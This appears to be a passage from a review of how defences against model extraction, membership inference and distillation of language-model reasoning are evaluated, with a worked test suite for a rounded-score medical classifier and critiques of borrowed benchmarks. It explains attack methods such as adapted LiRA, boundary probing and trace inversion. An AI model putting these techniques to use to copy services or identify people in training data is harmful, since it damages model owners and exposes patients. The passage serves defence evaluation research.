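Watermarking, a defence against model theft, could expose people whose records are in the training data. The owner adds unusual records to that data, often with wrong labels, and later checks whether a suspected copy has learned them. Duddu and colleagues found no direct test of the effect on privacy. They conjecture it from attacks that plant mislabelled records to make other records easier to identify. Conversely, a strong defence against membership inference could weaken the signal that dataset inference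 uses to recognise stolen models. Dataset inference checks whether a suspect model treats the owner's training data differently from other data.

Waheed and colleagues later tested two of these measures against extraction. Removing outliers lowered the target's accuracy but had no clear effect on the copy's fidelity. Stronger training on adversarial examples raised fidelity by about eight points on CIFAR-10 but made the target less accurate. For census records, they compared only different strengths of this training and gave no extraction result for an undefended target, so their comparison cannot show whether the defence made extraction easier.

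### A worked suite for rounded scores

Suppose a company sells access to a classifier that recognises 20 skin conditions from photographs. It returns the most likely condition and a confidence score for each of the 20, rounded to one decimal place. The company claims that rounding stops a customer with up to 50,000 queries from making a useful copy of the classifier or finding out whose photographs it was trained on.

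The company first has to put numbers on the claim. For membership, it might promise that no attack will identify more than 1% of the most exposed records at an FPR of 0.1%. For extraction, it might promise to remove at least half of what the attacker gains by querying the model:

share of gain removed = (*A*_full − *A*_rounded) / (*A*_full − *A*_none).

Here *A*_full is the accuracy of the best copy made from unrounded scores, *A*_rounded is the accuracy of the best copy made from rounded scores, and *A*_none is the accuracy of the best model the attacker could train without queries. If these are 80%, 78% and 60%, rounding has removed only a tenth of the accuracy the attacker gains from queries. The limits are examples, and the company should set its own before testing.

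Rounding happens after training, so the tester can use one set of models for every comparison. The tester can follow Aerni and colleagues' protocol, with 64 models and 500 mislabelled photographs as canaries. Mislabelled photographs suit this defence because rounding does not change what the model memorises. The tester keeps all photographs of one patient together, either in a training set or out of it, then runs each attack on the full scores, the rounded scores and the predicted class alone.

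Standard LiRA would handle the rounded scores badly. Confidences of 0.96 and 0.9999 convert to about 3.2 and 9.2 on LiRA's scale, but both round to 1.0, which converts to infinity. An adapted attacker rounds the shadow models' scores too and counts how often each value occurs. If 1.0 is returned by 24 of 32 shadow models trained with a photograph and 6 of 32 trained without it, that score is four times as likely for a member.

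The attacker can recover some of the lost detail by querying the model with slightly altered copies of the photograph. If the confidence is about 0.94, the model will return 0.9 for most copies, but 1.0 for the few that cross 0.95. The share that cross indicates how close the original is to the boundary. The attacker can train a small classifier on the shadow models' answers to combine this evidence.

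| Attacker sees or has | Attack | Budget | Reason | Result that refutes the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full scores | LiRA and RMIA | 63 shadow models, 18 queries per record | Control: shows that the attacks work | None, but the test is void if they fail |
| Rounded scores | LiRA and RMIA, adapted to rounding | As above | Uses everything the service returns | More than 1% of canaries found |
| Predicted class | Altered copies and boundary search | 10,000 queries per record | Rounding leaves the class unchanged | More than 1% of canaries found |
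| Full scores, with either set of photographs below | Extraction | 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 queries | Control: gives *A*_full | None, but the test is void if querying brings no gain |
| Rounded scores and similar skin photographs | Extraction using the scores as returned, the class alone or repaired scores | As above | Suitable data usually give the best copy | Less than half the gain removed at any budget |
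| Rounded scores and unrelated public photographs | The same three methods | As above | Allows comparison with Knockoff Nets results | Less than half the gain removed at any budget |
| Own labelled photographs | Ordinary training | No queries | Gives *A*_none | None |
| A copy made from rounded scores | Membership inference on the copy | No further queries | The service cannot limit queries to the copy | More than 1% of canaries found |

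Every extraction attacker should start from the same public pretrained model. The tester should run the extraction tests several times with different random seeds and report fidelity as well as accuracy. For membership inference, the tester should also report the true positive rate on ordinary photographs.

The last row of the table combines the two attacks. A stolen copy might reveal who was in the target's training data, as the student models did in Aerni and colleagues' test of data-free distillation.

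The suite leaves out white-box attacks on the target because the company makes no claims about them. It also leaves out attacks that calculate the weights directly, because they need unrounded scores. Attacks that generate their own images are a lower priority, since an attacker with real skin photographs can usually do better.

The tester should first run the attacks that use only the predicted class. Rounding the scores cannot protect better than hiding them, so if these attacks break a limit, the tester can reject that part of the claim without building more complicated attacks. If the model overfits, the membership claim will probably fail at this stage, as MemGuard's did. The result for extraction is harder to predict, because in Tang and colleagues' tests hiding the scores gave little protection with 10 classes but more with 100 or more.

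The company also needs to know whether another defence would do better. The tester should run the membership attacks on a model trained to limit overfitting and on one trained with DP-SGD, with each model's accuracy as close as possible to the original's. If the company adopts either model, the tester has to repeat the extraction tests, because a model that memorises less may be easier to copy.

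## How earlier publications shape later choices

A company that tests its own service can start from the claim it wants to make, but researchers who test a new defence often start from earlier papers. They reuse the datasets, target models and attacks from those papers, and sometimes the assumptions about the attacker. This makes results easier to compare, but it also means that later papers can repeat a weak test.

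### Datasets, models and query budgets

Oliynyk and colleagues compared the datasets and models used in the 47 papers on stealing image classifiers that they reviewed. The papers used more than 20 datasets to train target models, but 38 papers used CIFAR-10, 21 used MNIST (handwritten digits) and 18 used Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). Only two papers used none of these three. The most common target was a ResNet34, in 20 papers, and the most common substitute was a ResNet18, in 22. None of the papers attacked a vision transformer, although such models were among the most accurate on CIFAR-10 at the time.

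Results do not always carry over even between popular datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. Attacks generally do better against MNIST classifiers than against classifiers trained on harder datasets, and one attack that sends random noise works on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. Success on either dataset is weak evidence of how an attack would do against a classifier of medical scans.

The popular datasets also seem to have shaped the usual query budget. Most experiments used fewer than 50,000 queries, and hardly any used between 50,000 and 100,000. Oliynyk and colleagues explain that the size of the image collection limits attackers who send real images, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training images. The usual budget is therefore weak evidence of what a real service would charge or allow.

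Chen and colleagues, who designed the QUEEN defence, also give a Knockoff Nets attacker 50,000 queries, but they do so because they consider this enough for the attacker to reach the best possible accuracy. A tester can check such a judgement by trying several query budgets. *MISLEADER* (2025), which proposes another extraction defence, tries several on CIFAR-10.

### Borrowed settings and borrowed results

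The defence in *D-ADD* monitors each customer's recent queries and returns random labels if those queries look too different from the training data. *D-ADD* follows one earlier defence paper in its choice of five datasets. It follows another, by Kariyappa and Qureshi, in its choice of model architectures and of the images that a Knockoff Nets attacker sends.

For Fashion-MNIST, this meant trying to copy a clothing classifier by sending it images of handwritten digits. Even without a defence, the copy was only 48.7% accurate, compared with 90.5% for the target. DFME, which needs no images but far more queries, produced a copy with 87.5% accuracy. The designers tested their own defence against both attacks, so the borrowed images did limited harm to that result. But they compared three rival defences using only Knockoff Nets, so the Fashion-MNIST ranking relies on an attack that works poorly.

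The same paper, *D-ADD*, improves on precedent in its choice of honest customers. Researchers usually test detectors with honest customers whose images come from the target's own test set, which *D-ADD* calls "overly idealized". *D-ADD* added customers with images from other sources. With the detector set to accept 95% of honest queries, the share of malicious queries it missed on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.03% in the usual test to as much as 5.7% in the harder one. The detector still did well, but the usual test had made the task look easier than it was.

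Researchers sometimes appear to borrow results as well as settings. *D-ADD* and *MISLEADER* both compare their defences with EDM, an older defence that trains several models to disagree about unfamiliar images. For copies made by the Knockoff Nets attack on models defended with EDM, both papers report the same accuracies on three datasets, to two decimal places. Separate training runs would almost never agree so closely, so at least one paper probably took the figures from an earlier publication. The papers report different accuracies for copies of undefended models.

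| Dataset | Copy under EDM, both papers | Undefended copy, *D-ADD* | Undefended copy, *MISLEADER* |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 51.34% | 97.23% | 90.18% |
| CIFAR-10 | 68.50% | 87.11% | 85.39% |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.16% | 49.31% | 53.04% |

On CIFAR-100, EDM appears to lower the copy's accuracy by about 8 points in one paper and 12 in the other, although both report the same accuracy with the defence in place. A figure taken from an earlier paper is a fair baseline only if the target, the attack and the training also match. *D-ADD* also reports 51.0% accuracy for a CIFAR-100 copy made under Adaptive Misinformation, slightly higher than for the copy made with no defence, so the two figures may well come from different set-ups.

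### Evidence of strength, or permission

When researchers cite earlier work for their choice of attack, the citation may provide evidence that the attack is strong in conditions like their own. It may also show only that other people have used the attack, which makes the choice look acceptable but doesn't show how hard the test was.

For their critical review, Jebreel and colleagues chose the most-cited attacks from leading venues. The 13 papers had 13,738 citations in January 2026, an average of more than 1,000 each. Selecting by citations suits a review of influential work and makes it harder to pick attacks that fit an argument, but it would be a poor way to choose attacks for testing a defence. Citations take years to accumulate, and the 13 include LiRA and RMIA but not newer attacks such as PMIA, which beat both in its designers' offline tests. Researchers also cite a paper because it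 came first, or to criticise it. Jebreel and colleagues found that researchers had tested most of the 13 attacks on overfitted or uncompetitive models.

*CREDIT* (2026), which proposes a way to prove that someone has copied a model, uses two extraction attacks that it calls "representative and widely studied". In one, the attacker trains a substitute to match the target's outputs. In the other, based on Knockoff Nets, the attacker sends randomly chosen images. *CREDIT* describes this attacker as weaker but realistic. Choosing by popularity produced two rather similar attacks, since both attackers train on the target's answers and neither tries to remove the evidence of copying.

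A claim about which attack is strongest can also be true for an undefended service but false for a defended one. *ADS-C* (2026) adapts antidistillation sampling to classifiers and assumes an attacker who trains on the confidence scores, which it calls "the strongest and most common variant" when a service reveals them. Scores do usually help against an undefended service. But this defence alters the scores, and an attacker can respond by keeping only the top label. In Tang and colleagues' tests of Prediction Poisoning, another defence that alters scores, that produced a more accurate copy than training on the altered scores.

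Evidence that one version of an attack is weak does not justify leaving out every later version. The D-ADD paper left out attacks like that of Papernot and colleagues because an earlier paper had reported that they produce inaccurate copies. That is a better reason than custom, and the finding is consistent with the attack's original purpose of making adversarial examples. But when Chen and colleagues tested QUEEN, they combined an improved version of the attack with D-DAE, which repairs altered scores, and copied an undefended classifier with 74.4% accuracy.

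Researchers usually choose LiRA for its strength. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models*, compared two fine-tuning methods using LiRA "due to its efficacy", with a simpler loss attack as a supplement. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* cites four papers to show that LiRA is widely regarded as the state of the art. It separately justifies testing only black-box attacks, on the grounds that real attackers are more likely to see only the outputs and would gain little from seeing the parameters. Readers can check that argument against the model in question more easily than they can check LiRA's general reputation.

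*Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) reports experiments that add near-copies of a record to the training data, which makes it harder to tell whether the exact record was there. LiRA dropped to chance, but this could have been because the near-copies disrupted only LiRA's particular calculation. The researchers therefore added RMIA, which compares the record with others from the population. On 24 vulnerable records, RMIA had an AUC of 0.68 without the near-copies and 0.48 with them. The first figure matters as much as the second because it shows that RMIA worked on these records before the change. An attacker could still detect that the content was present, though not whether the exact record was.

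*Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* uses Shokri and colleagues' older attack and gives convenience as the reason. But RMIA also needs only the model's outputs and works with a few reference models, and the agents already had to train four shadow classifiers for the older attack. Convenience therefore does not favour either attack.

An easy attack is acceptable for testing whether agents can follow an audit specification, and two of the three models tested succeeded in all 18 of their runs. But each run also produces a "Security Posture Score" for the clinical model, and one of the score's four components is resistance to membership inference. The score's weights and thresholds come from another paper by the same author, and nobody has validated them independently. A hospital that adopted the score would be relying on those weights and on an attack chosen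 partly for convenience.

### One distillation test, used six times

Savani and colleagues tested ADS against an attacker who sends each prompt once and trains on the answers exactly as received. They say they used maths problems because a student needs high-quality reasoning traces to do well on them, but they do not explain why they chose this attacker.

Libon and colleagues found the same attacker in five later works: the defences DOGe, PART, TraceGuard and Trace Rewriting, and the benchmark DistillGuard. The tests differed only in their problems and models. Fang and colleagues used the same set-up for another defence, except that they gave the attacker token probabilities. Repeating an attacker across six works adds no evidence that real attackers behave this way, though it can make the attacker look like an established standard. ADS protected much less when other researchers let the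 attacker repeat prompts, clean the text or reweight it.

Some papers also conclude more than the narrow test supports. *DOGe* (2025) retrains the target model's last layer, which turns internal calculations into token probabilities, so that student models learn less from its answers. The paper concludes that this makes outputs "inherently resistant to imitation", but testing one attacker who does not try to repair the answers cannot establish that.

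Jiang, who built DistillGuard, justifies using what the paper calls a "naive attacker" on the grounds that a defence that fails against this attacker will also fail against stronger ones. The argument is sound and suits a study in which most defences failed, but designers who report that their defence succeeded cannot use it. The result is an upper bound on a defence's effectiveness, not a lower bound as Jiang describes it, because a stronger attacker could only make the defence look worse.

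Assumptions about the service can also become outdated. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, from October 2026, still assumes a service that returns full reasoning traces. Some do, but Libon and colleagues note that OpenAI shows only summaries for its o-series models and that Anthropic summarises the reasoning of Claude 4. Summaries call for different attacks, such as trace inversion, which Allouah and colleagues describe. It trains a separate model to reconstruct detailed reasoning from the summary and the answer. A company that shows only summaries should include trace inversion in its test suite, while attacks that copy full traces would be irrelevant.

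The October paper does challenge another inherited habit, measuring how much a defence harms customers only by the target's accuracy. In its tests, ADS sometimes switched to another language partway through answering an English question. A customer would notice this even if the final answer was correct.

### When repeating a test is useful

Libon and colleagues kept the dataset, models and training set-up of the original ADS test to show that the attacker's assumptions mattered. If they had also changed the student model, a reader could have attributed the different result to that. Javaheri and colleagues used different models, but generated the defended answers with the ADS designers' published code and the same proxy model. This makes it less likely that ADS did badly because of an implementation error.

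Aerni and colleagues, who criticise weak evaluations, also relied on precedent when they tested defences only on CIFAR-10. They gave three reasons: most earlier evaluations of privacy defences used it, their experiments were expensive, and well-known critiques of defences against adversarial examples had also used a single dataset. The first reason is good, because they wanted to show what those earlier evaluations had missed. The third adds little by itself. One dataset is enough to refute a general claim, but someone claiming that a new defence works on many kinds of data cannot use the same justification.

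A shared dataset also lets researchers reuse each other's models. Aerni and colleagues thank Matthew Jagielski for supplying the 20,000 CIFAR-10 classifiers they used to measure the exposure of individual images. Few teams would have the resources to train that many for one experiment.

Shared code can prevent mistakes, but testers still have to choose the settings. *PrivacyGuard* (2025) presents a toolkit that includes LiRA and RMIA. In its demonstration on CIFAR-10, online LiRA gave an empirical ε of 2.37 and offline LiRA gave 1.11. A tester who reported only that they "ran LiRA with PrivacyGuard" would omit whether the attack was online or offline, which here changed the measured leakage by more than a factor of two.

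Standard tests also make it harder for designers to pick an attack that happens to fail against their defence. If readers expect LiRA, a designer who reports only a loss-threshold attack has to explain why. But designers can also build a defence around the expected attack. MemGuard did well against attack classifiers like the one it was built to mislead, then failed against simple threshold attacks.

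Peer review has not reliably prevented weak tests. Four of the five methods that Aerni and colleagues re-tested came from peer-reviewed papers. Oliynyk and colleagues report that adaptive attacks are now a de facto standard for testing defences against adversarial examples, and they call for similar guidelines for defences against model extraction. They also want conference organisers to encourage the publication of negative results. If researchers publish only the attacks and defences that worked, others may unknowingly repeat failed experiments, and designers may keep comparing their work with defences that someone has already broken in private.
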